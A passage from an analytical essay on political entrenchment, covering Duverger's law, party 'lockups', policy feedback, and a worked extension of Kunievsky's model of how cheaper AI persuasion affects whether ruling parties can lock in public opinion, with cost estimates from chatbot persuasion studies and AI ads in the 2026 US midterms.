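
Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, covers both deliberate strategies and lock-in that nobody designed. He also includes cultural entrenchment, which Levinson and Sachs exclude by taking preferences as given. One of his historical cases is European land inheritance. Primogeniture passed an estate to the eldest son, and entail stopped him from selling it, so great families kept their land intact and, with it, their political power. In a review of the book, Saint-Paul (2022) adds that if the balance of power in society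 shifts and the entrenched arrangement cannot adapt, the eventual adjustment may be violent.

### How two parties keep the others out

In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger proposed that elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, tend to produce two main parties. Others came to call this Duverger's law.

One reason party systems survive is that a party whose support is spread evenly across the country can win a lot of votes but very few seats. In the British election of 1983, an alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats won 25 percent of the vote but only 23 of the 650 seats, while Labour won 28 percent and 209 seats.

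Voters also anticipate this. Suppose candidate A has 40 percent support, B has 35 and C has 25, and C's supporters prefer B to A. If they all vote for C, A wins. If a quarter of them switch to B, B wins with just over 41 percent. Voters who expect C to lose therefore have a reason to switch. Their switching makes C lose by more, which gives the remaining supporters a stronger reason to switch next time. This is another case of increasing returns, driven by voters' expectations of one another. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush won with 48.8 percent of the vote, while Ralph Nader, a third-party candidate, took votes that might have won Al Gore the state and therefore the presidency.

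Duverger's law has plenty of exceptions. Canada has used first-past-the-post voting throughout its history and has had more than two significant parties for about a century, partly because some parties are strong in particular regions. The law also doesn't predict which two parties will dominate. Labour displaced the Liberals in Britain in the 1920s under the same voting rules.

American states adopted plurality rule largely because they were tired of repeating elections, not to protect two parties. Issacharoff and Pildes (2024) recount in *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* that many early state constitutions required the winner to have a majority, and if nobody had one, the election failed. One Massachusetts office took twelve ballots to fill. Vermont held ten runoffs for a single congressional seat, until one of the candidates died.

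Other barriers are more deliberate, because the established parties write the election rules and can use them to keep out competitors. In their 1998 article *Politics as Markets*, Issacharoff and Pildes described such rules as a "lockup", a corporate-law term for a device that protects a company's managers from a takeover. The established parties can require new parties to collect many signatures, forbid two parties to nominate the same candidate, and stop the loser of a party primary from running as an independent. The article warned that if courts did not intervene, a two-party Congress would be free to form a "bipartisan cartel". *We Are Not Interested*, a 2016 law-review note, uses the same phrase. Courts have struck down some of the harsher ballot-access rules, but in 1997 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban joint nominations.

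The two parties can still defeat each other. Every American president since 1853 has been a Democrat or a Republican, and the presidency has changed hands between them six times since the start of 1993. Keeping out third parties may even encourage alternation, because voters fed up with the government have only one realistic alternative.

It also doesn't stop the two parties from changing what they stand for. Donald Trump sought the Reform Party's nomination for the 2000 election without success, and later took over the Republican Party from within. Protect Democracy's *Trapped in a Two-Party System* lists party primaries and winner-take-all elections among the reasons America has only two parties. A dissident who can win a primary has little need to start a new party. In 1998, Issacharoff and Pildes worried about majority parties entrenching themselves. They now worry as much about minority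 factions that capture a party through its primaries.

Conversely, a policy can survive while the parties alternate in power. Levinson and Sachs imagine that Republicans in Ohio pass a law that lets only people with a certain amount of wealth vote. The Democrats cannot win at first, but they start winning again after they adapt to the new electorate by moving their platform close to the Republicans'. Elections are then competitive and power changes hands, but most of the Republicans' policy survives. Spending on poor people stays low whichever party governs, because poor people can't vote.

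A rival could adapt in the same way if a government changed voters' minds instead of taking away their votes.

### Feedback that fails or backfires

Increasing returns cannot explain everything that lasts. Page shows that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect where a process ends up.

Page alters the urn to show that increasing returns are not enough to make the outcome depend on early draws. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but one colour gains far more from being drawn and eventually fills almost the whole urn, whatever came out first. Similarly, two rival policies might both build support while in force, and the one that builds it much faster would win from almost any starting point.

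Page uses an urn with four colours in two pairs to show that increasing returns are not necessary for early events to have lasting effects. Drawing one colour adds a ball of its partner, so no colour reinforces itself, yet early draws still determine which pair dominates. American health insurance developed partly in this indirect way. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from attracting workers with higher pay, so they offered health benefits instead. Workers came to expect these, and insurers built their business around employers, which made it harder for individual plans to compete. Page, drawing on Jacob Hacker's history of the subject, argues that the constraints mattered as much as any increasing returns.

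Page also shows that, contrary to a common reading, the order of past draws doesn't matter in the ordinary Pólya urn. The probabilities for the next draw depend only on how many of each colour have come out so far. Three reds followed by a black leave the urn in the same state as a black followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1 in 20. If the order of events matters in politics, as historians usually believe, the urn is a poor model of why it matters.

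A policy can also last a very long time even if history doesn't matter in the long run. Suppose a law in force has a 5 percent chance of repeal in each term, and a repealed law has a 20 percent chance of coming back. On average, the law lasts 20 terms before it is repealed, or 80 years if terms last four years. Yet over the very long run it will be in force 80 percent of the time, whether or not it was in force at the start. This follows from a theorem that Page thinks social scientists neglect. If a process has a limited number of possible states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can eventually get from any state to any other, then its starting point stops mattering. Someone who claims that a policy is locked in for good has to show which of these conditions fails.

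Governments do sometimes end policies that have organised beneficiaries. The Social Security Act of 1935 also set up a federal programme to support poor families with children, which a Republican Congress and a Democratic president abolished in 1996. Its recipients were politically weak and unpopular with much of the public, while nearly every worker could expect a pension. Britain phased out tax relief on mortgage interest and ended it in 2000, although homeowners there had much the same reasons to defend it as American homeowners did.

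Feedback can also turn people against a programme. In 1988 Congress added protection against catastrophic medical costs to Medicare and charged better-off pensioners extra for it. They were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Page also models this kind of feedback with an urn of red and black balls, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds a ball of the other. If 60 percent of the balls are red, the next ball added has a 60 percent chance of being black, so the mix drifts back towards half and half.

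Looking only at famous survivors makes it easy to overestimate policy feedback. A fair test would follow a large group of programmes, including forgotten ones, from the day they became law, and compare those that created strong constituencies with those that did not.

### What persuasion could produce directly

A government can use persuasion to change what people believe and want. This may win support for a law that gives a hospital more revenue or raises the number of votes needed for repeal, but persuasion alone cannot do either.

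| Mechanism | Example | Works mainly through |
|---|---|---|
| Legal barriers to repeal | Constitutional amendment rules | Rules |
| Barriers to new parties | Signature requirements, bans on joint nominations | Rules |
| Organised beneficiaries | Medicare, the mortgage deduction | Interests |
| Plans that depend on a policy | People who save less because of Social Security | Interests |
| Weakened opponents | Restrictions on Wisconsin's unions | Rules and interests |
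| Fear of wasting a vote | Supporters of third parties | Rules and opinion |
| A sense of having earned a benefit | Social Security's payroll taxes | Interests and opinion |
| Growing approval of a policy | A possible cause of Social Security's survival | Opinion |
| Outlooks that filter new evidence | Pierson's account of political beliefs | Opinion |

Persuasion could directly produce the last two and strengthen or weaken the two above them. A campaign might convince people that they have earned a pension, but this would be easier if they had actually been paying for one. It might also convince voters that a third party has a chance, which would weaken the two-party system.

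The mechanisms that depend on interests renew themselves. A pensioner gets a reason to defend Social Security every month, whether or not any politician makes the case for it. Lorvians whom Party A has persuaded to support the motorway toll get no such recurring reason to support it, and they have to pay each time they use the motorway.

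## When does a ruling party gain from making opinion more united?

Kunievsky's model assumes that support for the toll doesn't fade after a campaign ends, but stays where one government leaves it until another government pays to change it. Even with this assumption, a party that faces a rival pays to make opinion more united only if most people already agree with it and persuasion is fairly expensive.

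### The rules of the model

The model has one policy, which each member of the public either supports or opposes. Each government inherits the share of the public that supports the policy, *p*, and may pay to change it. The resulting share decides the policy for that term, under the same majority rule as for the Lorvian toll, and the next government inherits that share.

A government gains *H* from getting the policy it wants for one term. Each extra point of change in the support share costs more than the last. In the numerical work, Kunievsky assumes that a change of *x* costs *kx*², where *k* is the persuasion cost. Better AI persuasion would reduce *k*. If *H* is 1 and *k* is 10, moving opinion by 10 points costs 0.1, 20 points costs 0.4 and 30 points costs 0.9. A government would make a 30-point change to get its way for one term, but not a 32-point change, which costs slightly more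 than 1.

Whether a government wants the policy can change from term to term, because it depends on which of two states of the world is drawn at random when the term begins. One elite (Kunievsky's word for a group that governs) wants the policy in state 1 but not in state 0, and its rival wants the reverse. State 1 has probability π each term, regardless of what happened before, and the government learns the state before it acts.

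Lorvia's toll might benefit the coast in some years and the inland towns in others, depending on where the freight is going. Party A represents the coast and Party B the inland towns, so they disagree about the toll in every term but sometimes swap sides. Real parties seldom trade positions at random like this. But Kunievsky's first result is about how a lone government prepares for a change of mind, which it would never need to do if it always wanted the same thing.

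### Why a lone government prefers a divided public

Suppose Party A governs Lorvia for two terms with no rival. In the first term, it wants the toll, which already has 70 percent support. There is an even chance that it will want to abolish the toll in the second term. If it has left support at 70 percent, it would then have to pay 0.4 to lower support by 20 points.

It is cheaper to do part of the work now. With a discount factor, β, of 0.9, Party A's best choice is to reduce support to about 64 percent at once, for about 0.04. If it does want to abolish the toll next term, the remaining 14 points will cost 0.19. The expected bill, discounted to the present, falls from 0.18 to 0.12. So Party A campaigns mildly against its own policy while that policy is in force, though never by enough to lose the majority. (Kunievsky's paper does not contain this example or the other Lorvian figures below,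 which apply its formulas to round numbers.)

Kunievsky proves that the same logic holds when a single elite governs forever. The elite never moves opinion further from an even split, so an evenly split public stays that way. An even split is useful to an elite that cannot predict which policy it will want, because a tiny push is then enough to create a majority for either position. The elite may also leave opinion where it is if persuasion takes a lot of resources or if it cares little about the future.

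The paper also argues that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split. Its proof compares a high and a low cost of persuading people today while holding the value of the future fixed. But if persuasion also becomes cheaper in later terms, the ruling party has less need to prepare for them, which can cancel the effect of the lower cost today. In the Lorvian example it cancels exactly, and Party A reduces support from 70 to 64 percent whether *k* is 10 or 5.

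Cheaper persuasion does change whether a government acts at all. If *k* were 40, Party A would leave the 70 percent majority alone, because even the cheapest way of preparing to reverse it would cost more than the party would gain. In Kunievsky's numerical results, too, the lone elite intervenes across a much wider range of starting points as costs fall.

### When Party A builds a lock

Now suppose that Party A governs in the first term and Party B in the second, which is also the last. Party B's decision is easy to work out. If the majority already favours what it wants, it does nothing. If not, it has to bring support to exactly one half, since going further would cost more and gain nothing. It will pay for this only if the cost is below *H*. The largest change it would pay for is the deterrence margin, Δ. Since *k*Δ² = *H*,

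Δ = √(*H*/*k*).

With *H* at 1 and *k* at 10, Δ is about 0.32. If Party B dislikes the policy, it will therefore reverse a majority of 75 percent but not one of 85 percent. Kunievsky calls the two boundary points, ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ, semi-locks, which here are at 82 and 18 percent. At the boundary Party B is indifferent, and Kunievsky assumes that it leaves opinion alone.

Party A can foresee that if it leaves support between 18 and 82 percent, it will get nothing from the second term, because Party B will have its way and always wants the opposite. Leaving support at 82 percent guarantees a toll, whatever Party B wants. The toll is worth *H* to Party A if it still wants one, which has probability π. From the standpoint of the first term, the lock is therefore worth βπ*H*. With β at 0.9 and π at 0.5, this comes to 0.45.

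Suppose Party A wants the toll now and inherits a majority in favour of it, *p*₀. The toll is already in force, so the only reason to spend anything on persuasion is to reach the lock. Party A does this if

*k*(½ + Δ − *p*₀)² < βπ*H*.

A budget of 0.45 is enough to shift support by about 21 points, so Party A locks in opinion only if it inherits more than about 60 percent support. If it inherits 65 percent, it spends 0.28 to raise support to 82 percent, which achieves the lock. If it inherits 55 percent, the lock would cost 0.71, so it does nothing and Party B decides what happens next.

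The table shows Party A's best choice for every level of support it might inherit, in a term when it wants the toll.

| Inherited support | What Party A does | Toll in Party A's term? | Policy in Party B's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18% | Nothing | No | No toll |
| 18–26% | Lowers support to 18% | No | No toll |
| 26–50% | Raises support to 50% | Yes | Whatever Party B wants |
| 50–60% | Nothing | Yes | Whatever Party B wants |
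| 60–82% | Raises support to 82% | Yes | Toll |
| Above 82% | Nothing | Yes | Toll |

The strangest result is in the 18–26 percent row, where Party A campaigns against a toll it wants. With 20 percent support, introducing the toll would cost Party A 0.9 and bring in 1, a net gain of only 0.1. At almost no cost, Party A can instead make sure there is no toll next term. This is worth 0.45, because Party A has an even chance of not wanting the toll by then.

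Party A never builds a lock from an even split. Raising support from 50 to 82 percent costs exactly as much as bringing it back down, and the lock is by definition the point where bringing it down would cost Party B the full *H*. So Party A would have to pay *H* for something worth βπ*H*, which is always less, because the benefit comes later and Party A may no longer want it. If it starts with a majority against the toll, a lock in favour is even more expensive. The general condition is that Party A must inherit support of more than

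½ + Δ(1 − √(βπ)),

which is always above one half. A party can therefore use persuasion to make a large majority larger, but it cannot profitably manufacture a locked-in majority from a divided public. This result depends on both parties paying the same price for persuasion.

The lock is only "semi" because the policy stays in place but Party A is not guaranteed to benefit. If Party A no longer wants the toll in the second term, Party B wants it, and Party A has paid to entrench its rival's policy. This happens half the time when π is one half. In the other half, Party B holds office and wants to abolish the toll but does not, which is lock-in by the test used for Social Security and the Affordable Care Act.

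### Cheaper persuasion makes locks rarer

A fall in *k* helps Party A push opinion further for the same money, but it also helps Party B push it back, so the lock has to be further from one half. Party A's reach is always √(βπ) times Δ, or 67 percent of Δ in this example, so as Δ grows, the lock moves away faster than Party A's reach increases.

| Persuasion cost (*k*) | Support needed for a lock | Support Party A must inherit | Largest push worth paying for |
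|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
| 20 | 72% | 57% | 15 points |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 21 points |
| 5 | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| 4 | 100% | 66% | 34 points |
| Below 4 | None possible | – | – |

When *k* is below 4*H*, no majority is safe. Even if every Lorvian supported the toll, Party B could bring support down to one half at a cost of *k*/4, which is less than the *H* it would gain. Kunievsky correctly observes that cheaper persuasion produces a more cohesive public when a lock is still worth building. But a party then needs a larger majority to start from, so it will build fewer locks.

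The deterrence margin depends only on the ratio of *H* to *k*, so doubling what is at stake has the same effect as halving the persuasion cost. If the toll were worth 3 to each party instead of 1, a persuasion cost of 10 would be too low for any lock. In this model, parties can lock in minor policies more easily than the ones they care about most. Kunievsky's results for longer horizons also show a stronger pull towards an even split as *H* rises.

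The required majority also depends heavily on how sure Party A is that it will keep wanting the toll. If π is 0.9 instead of 0.5, Party A will build the lock with 53 percent support instead of 60. If π is 0.1, so that its present wish for a toll is unusual, it needs 72 percent. Impatience also raises the required support, which is 66 percent when π and β are both 0.5.

Most real disputes between parties are closer to the case where π is high and parties rarely change their minds. For example, Republican and Democratic administrations have not swapped sides on the Mexico City Policy since 1984. The need for a 60 percent majority therefore comes partly from assuming that parties change their minds often. If Party A is almost certain to keep wanting the toll, 52 percent is enough when *k* is 10 and β is 0.9. Party A still has to pay for a 30-point campaign, and the lock still disappears if *k*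 falls below 4*H*.

### Many terms of alternation

In the two-term version, Party B has no later term to plan for, so Kunievsky also calculates what happens when the two elites alternate for 600 terms. These results come from solving the model on a computer for particular values of *k*, π, β and *H*, so they aren't general theorems like the one for a lone elite.

The calculation looks for a Markov-perfect equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither party could do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. "Perfect" means this holds in every situation that might arise, which rules out threats a party would not carry out. "Markov" means the parties respond to the past only through what still affects their possible gains and losses, which in Lorvia is the present support share and state of the world. A government that inherits 70 percent support acts the same way whether its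 rival has just campaigned for the toll or the public has liked tolls for a century. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, describe this as letting bygones be bygones.

Maskin and Tirole's main practical reason for restricting players to Markov strategies is that games played over many periods often have many equilibria. The restriction removes a lot of them, so the model makes sharper predictions. It also makes models easier to simulate. Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, since nobody pays attention to a past event merely because others do.

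But politicians remember what their rivals have done, and some forms of cooperation, such as de Figueiredo's truce, depend on that memory. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul found that when two parties make the best use of tacit cooperation, the way they share benefits does not follow a Markov process. Lorvia's parties might similarly agree not to use persuasion campaigns against each other. Kunievsky's method excludes such a truce because a party's strategy cannot depend on who moved public opinion. We therefore cannot use the model to determine whether parties that face each other repeatedly would fight over opinion in this way.

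Kunievsky finds that when persuasion is expensive, there are wide ranges of support in which neither elite acts, so opinion that starts there stays there. When persuasion is cheap, opinion moves to an even split, because no majority is large enough to deter the rival. When *k* is 10 and the states are equally likely, an elite with majority support is more likely to enlarge its majority, while one facing a hostile majority tends to pull opinion towards the middle. If one state is much more likely than the other, elites push harder to unite opinion in the likely state and to split it evenly in the unlikely one.

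Once opinion is evenly split, each government can adopt the policy it prefers without spending anything on persuasion. The resulting harm then starts and stops as the parties alternate in power, as it does with the Mexico City Policy in the United States. When persuasion is very cheap, the parties may use it little because neither can gain a lasting advantage from it.

The paper's abstract gives semi-locks more prominence than these results justify. It says the new persuasion technology gives rival elites a reason to seek them, but in the long-horizon results, stable majorities are most common where persuasion is expensive, and there the elites mostly keep majorities they inherited. The abstract does say that advances in persuasion could make the public either more or less polarized, which fairly describes what happens at intermediate costs. But if AI keeps making persuasion cheaper for both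 sides equally, the public in the model ends up divided, with no lock.

Over many terms, a lock may also be less valuable than the two-term example suggests. If both states are equally likely, a permanent toll suits each party in half of all terms, the same share as under an even split, where each party gets its way whenever it governs. A permanent lock favours one party in the long run only if one state is more common than the other. If Party A wants the toll 90 percent of the time, a permanent toll suits it in nine terms out of ten.

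A rival may also be able to undo a locked-in majority gradually. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, two changes of 16 points cost half as much in total as one of 32. Party B could reduce support from 82 to 66 percent in one term and to 50 percent in its next, at a cost of 0.25 each time instead of 1 all at once. This would work only if Party A did not spend another 0.25 to rebuild the majority in between.

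### Does majority opinion decide policy?

A locked-in majority is useful to Party A only if Party B cannot govern against it. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) tests this assumption for the United States. It compares Americans' answers to a large annual survey about important proposals before Congress with what Congress did on 103 issues between 2006 and 2022. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55 percent of them.

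Congress passed just over half of the proposals that a majority supported and about two in five of those that a majority opposed. In Kunievsky's model, where public opinion decides policy, those figures would be 100 percent and zero. According to the study, policy and opinion would probably agree more often across everything Congress deals with, since pollsters seldom ask about matters on which nearly everyone is content. Still, on contested issues, majority support raises a proposal's chances much less than it does in the model.

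Most of the mismatches arose because Congress failed to pass something popular, and the Senate was usually responsible. Of 69 popular proposals that needed approval from both chambers, the House passed 60 and the Senate 37. If Lorvia had a similar legislature, an even split would not be enough for Party B to abolish the toll. Party A could protect it with far less than 82 percent support, but much of that protection would come from the legislature's rules rather than from public opinion, as the model assumes. The model's rule is more realistic for a country where a simple parliamentary majority can change the law at once, although a government there may also be freer to ignore the public.

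The survey also suggests how hard it would be to reach a lock at 82 percent. The average proposal had 60 percent support. The bipartisan infrastructure act had 82 percent, and a plan to let the government negotiate drug prices had 89 percent, among the highest in the study. So majorities of this size exist, but not on the issues that most divide the parties. Republicans and Democrats are about equally numerous, and independents almost always fall between them, so if every supporter of one party favours a bill and only 30 percent of the other party's do, national support will be about 65 percent.

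By the same arithmetic, 82 percent support requires at least 64 percent of Party B's supporters, even if Party A's supporters are unanimous. Party A therefore has to win over most of Party B's supporters to build such a lock. If it won them over, Party B might well change its platform to keep the toll instead of waiting for a chance to abolish it, and the policy would then be popular with both parties rather than locked in.

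However, the survey might miss some successful locks, because it covers issues that Congress was considering, and a policy with overwhelming support can drop off the agenda. *Collective Representation in Congress* gives the example of the repeal of Prohibition, which pollsters rarely ask Americans about any more.

### An incumbent that might win again

In Kunievsky's model, the toll has no effect on elections. Party A leaves office after its term however popular its policy is, and Party B does the same after the next. *Is opinion-policy congruence rewarded at the ballot box?* (2024) tested whether voters reward governments for doing what they want, using more than 350 elections and public opinion on 166 issues. Governments whose policies had more public support did no better at the next election. This suggests that a party could make its policy very popular and still lose, though it does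 not prove that popular policies never win votes. Governments in trouble may adopt more of them, which would hide the benefit.

The assumption that Party A is certain to lose matters more. Suppose instead that it has an even chance of governing in the second term. It would then want opinion to be hard to move if Party B takes over, but easy to move if Party A stays in office and changes its mind. Kunievsky does not analyse this case, but we can work it out for two terms with the same numbers as before (*H* = 1, *k* = 10, β = 0.9 and π = 0.5).

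A lock is still worth 0.45 to Party A, because the toll will suit it half the time whoever governs. But Party A can now expect some benefit without a lock, because if it stays in office it can choose whether to keep the toll or pay to abolish it. It therefore gains less from building a lock than before, and builds one only if it inherits more than about 72 percent support, up from 60. With 65 percent, it would instead reduce support slightly, to about 62, much as a lone government would. As with strategic debt, a party has the strongest reason to bind its successor when it expects to be replaced.

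### What else the model assumes

In the model, only the government can change public opinion. Kunievsky justifies this on the grounds that a ruling elite has much more influence over the public than the opposition does. This assumption is more plausible for a government that controls the main broadcasters than for one that faces an independent press and a well-funded opposition. If Party B could campaign during Party A's term, Party A would have to spend resources defending the support it already had as well as winning more.

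Each party also knows exactly how much the other would spend to get its way. Party A needs this information because raising support by slightly too little is useless. If Party A raises support from 65 to 80 percent, it spends 0.23, and Party B can then reverse the majority for 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gains. A government unsure how much its rival would spend would have to aim higher than 82 percent or risk wasting the whole campaign.

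The model has only one issue, which makes the choice simpler than it would be in practice. A real government has to decide which of many policies to spend its persuasion budget on. Its rival can respond on a different issue, or offer to leave one policy alone in return for another. The two parties in the model also can't narrow their disagreement, for example by halving the toll.

The model also assumes that opinion never drifts back without a campaign, and that the cost of changing it depends only on how many people must be persuaded. Raising support from 50 to 60 percent costs the same as raising it from 80 to 90. In reality, the last people to be persuaded are probably the firmest opponents, so each additional point would cost Party A more as it approached the lock. Party B could begin with the most recent converts, who would probably be the easiest to win back. If so, building a lock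 would cost more than undoing it, and even a party that inherited 65 percent support might decide not to try.

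## What if one side can persuade more cheaply than the other?

In Kunievsky's model, moving opinion costs both elites the same, so Party A can never profitably build a lock from an even split. This changes if Party A can persuade more cheaply than its rival. Kunievsky does not analyse unequal costs, so the calculations below extend the two-term game and are not results from the paper.

### Two costs instead of one

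Let Party A's persuasion cost be k_A and Party B's k_B. The deterrence margin, the largest change Party B will pay for, is now √(*H*/k_B), so the lock is at

½ + √(*H*/k_B).

Party A's own cost does not appear in this formula. The position of the lock depends on what the rival would have to pay to break it, while Party A's cost determines whether it can afford to get there. From an even split, Party A has to move opinion by √(*H*/k_B), which costs k_A × *H*/k_B. The lock is worth βπ*H*, as before. Party A therefore builds it if

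k_A/k_B < βπ.

With β at 0.9 and π at 0.5, Party A's cost of persuasion must be less than 45 percent of its rival's. (For a lock against the toll, 1 − π replaces π.) As before, k_B must also be at least 4*H*, or no majority is safe, however cheaply Party A can persuade.

Only Party A's cost varies in the table. *H* stays at 1 and Party B's cost stays at 10, so the lock is always at 82 percent.

| Party A's cost (k_A) | As a share of Party B's | Support Party A must inherit to build the lock |
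|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% |
| 4.5 | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | Any |

If persuasion costs Party A a fifth of what it costs its rival, the party can start with 70 percent of Lorvians opposed to a toll and leave office with 82 percent supporting it.

The 45 percent threshold applies if Party A is as likely as not to change its mind about the toll (π = 0.5). If π is 0.9, which is closer to most real disputes between parties, the threshold rises to 81 percent, so a fairly small cost advantage is enough. The threshold falls if Party A might stay in office, because an even split would then be useful to it too. If it has an even chance of staying, Party A has to persuade at less than about 18 percent of its rival's cost when π is 0.5, or 39 percent when π is 0.9.

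Whether Party A can lock in opinion depends on the cost Party B will face in its own term. Suppose both parties start with a persuasion cost of 20, and Party A then acquires an AI system that reduces its own to 5. It can now raise support from 50 to 72 percent for 0.25. Party B would have to spend 1 to undo this at its original persuasion cost, but only 0.25 if it has bought the same system by the time it takes office. A technical lead of a few months is therefore worth little when terms last four years.

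### An advantage of office and an advantage of party

Governments can often reach the public in ways the opposition can't, through state broadcasters, advertising budgets and school curricula. Suppose these reduce the persuasion cost from 10 to 2 for whichever party is in office. Party A then has this advantage while it governs, and Party B gets the same advantage when it takes over.

| Who has the advantage | Party A's cost in its term | Party B's cost in its term | Can Party A build a lock? |
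|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | Yes, if it inherits 60% support |
| Whoever is in office | 2 | 2 | No |
| Party A | 2 | 10 | Yes, if it inherits 30% support |
| Party B | 10 | 2 | No |

A persuasion advantage that comes with holding office makes Party A less able to lock in opinion than it would be with no advantage. The advantage may still be dangerous for other reasons, for instance if the governing party uses it to avoid losing elections.

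Polish public television is an example of such an advantage changing hands. The Law and Justice party turned the broadcaster into a mouthpiece during its eight years in power. In December 2023, within days of taking office, the new government dismissed the managers and took control. Law and Justice had tried to prevent this by giving the power to appoint managers to a new council whose members served six-year terms, so the takeover led to a long legal dispute. The council was an attempt to keep an advantage of office after the party lost power, much like the insulated agencies that Moe described.

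A party can keep its advantage after losing power if the advantage comes from something tied to the party itself, such as a loyal private broadcaster, a voter database it owns, or a deal with an AI company that refuses to work for its rival. This also makes it harder for the rival to reverse public opinion gradually. If Party B tries to bring down an 82 percent majority in two steps, Party A can undo the first step before the second for 0.05 when its persuasion cost is 2, compared with 0.25 when it is 10.

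A party that can persuade at a fifth of its rival's cost would probably win a lot of elections. It might then stay in office and have little need to bind a successor.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Nobody has measured *k* for a real party, but researchers have estimated what it costs to win over one voter. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) began *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* with a survey experiment on 5,198 people. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. In a second experiment, with a newer model, 30- to 60-second campaign ads and three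 different issues, the chatbot again had no consistent advantage.

People in an experiment have to pay attention, whereas a campaign has to find an audience first. Chen and colleagues priced ads at $50 per thousand views, a figure campaign professionals had given them for the 2024 election. They also asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would survive among ordinary YouTube viewers. The median answer was 14 percent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 percent, which reduces an effect of 5 points to 0.05 points. At that rate, a campaign spends $100 on 2,000 views to win over one person.

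To estimate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty wins somebody over, a persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, lowered it to $48.

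These estimates don't establish that chatbots are cheaper, because they assume that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect while ads keep only 1 percent of theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and noticed that participants from Prolific engaged with the chatbot more readily than those who came from Meta. If ads kept 14 percent of their effect, as the median expert expected, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would be far more expensive.

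Even at face value, chatbots cost 48 to 74 percent as much as ads. A party with chatbots facing a rival that had only ads would just miss the 45 percent threshold but meet the 81 percent one. The comparison is rough, because the model's costs rise steeply with the size of the change and these are prices for the first few people. More importantly, either party can use both methods.

Reach was a bigger obstacle than price. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would win over about 5,500. If Meta showed the ad to 130 million American adults, the campaign could expect about 1.1 million conversations of reasonable length and 57,000 persuaded voters. That would be 0.04 percent of the people who saw the ad, while Party A needs to move 32 percent of Lorvians to build a lock from an even split. Conventional ads would do no better on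 these assumptions, since a month of them on YouTube would reach 42 million people and win over 21,000.

AI has become more persuasive since then. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved people's attitudes 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, while running a model for one costs pennies. But in Chen and colleagues' first Meta campaign, $3.63 of the $3.68 was spent on finding someone to talk to, and a better or cheaper model does little to reduce that cost.

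### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Republicans used AI in their advertising much more than Democrats did in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads, though not necessarily 90 percent of the spending.

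Other counts also include more Republican AI ads than Democratic ones. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* listed 33 AI ads, of which conservative or Republican sponsors had paid for 70 percent and liberal or Democratic ones for 18 percent. By 4 September the project had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its researchers look for news reports, AI disclaimers and synthetic images, so they miss ads that nobody has labelled or noticed. There are probably many of these, since more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

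AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put spending on political ads of all kinds at almost $3 billion by 9 August.

Javaid describes the Republicans' losses as "bruising" in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race.

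We can't tell from the result whether the ads failed. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and in 2026 the president was unpopular and voters were worried about the cost of living. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, or by less. Campaigns also put most of their money into close races, so comparing places with and without AI ads would be misleading. Measuring the effect would require something like an experiment, in which a campaign chose at random where to run AI ads and where to run ordinary ones.

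We can't be sure which way the ads pushed voters. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the left and right both distrust AI, and that a candidate who uses it risks sharing in the backlash. In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that an ad can affect viewers emotionally even when they know it is synthetic. Some of the ads may be meant for a candidate's existing supporters rather than undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that they mostly entertain those supporters online, which brings in followers and donations.

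Republicans' greater use of AI doesn't mean they can persuade people more cheaply. Democrats could have bought the same tools and mostly chose not to. The $187 million also includes spending on showing the ads, and AI lowers the cost of producing an ad but not the cost of airtime.

Data may be a more lasting advantage. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. A party with exclusive use of that data would keep the advantage after losing an election, but the companies have the data and can work for either side.

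### Suppliers that no election removes

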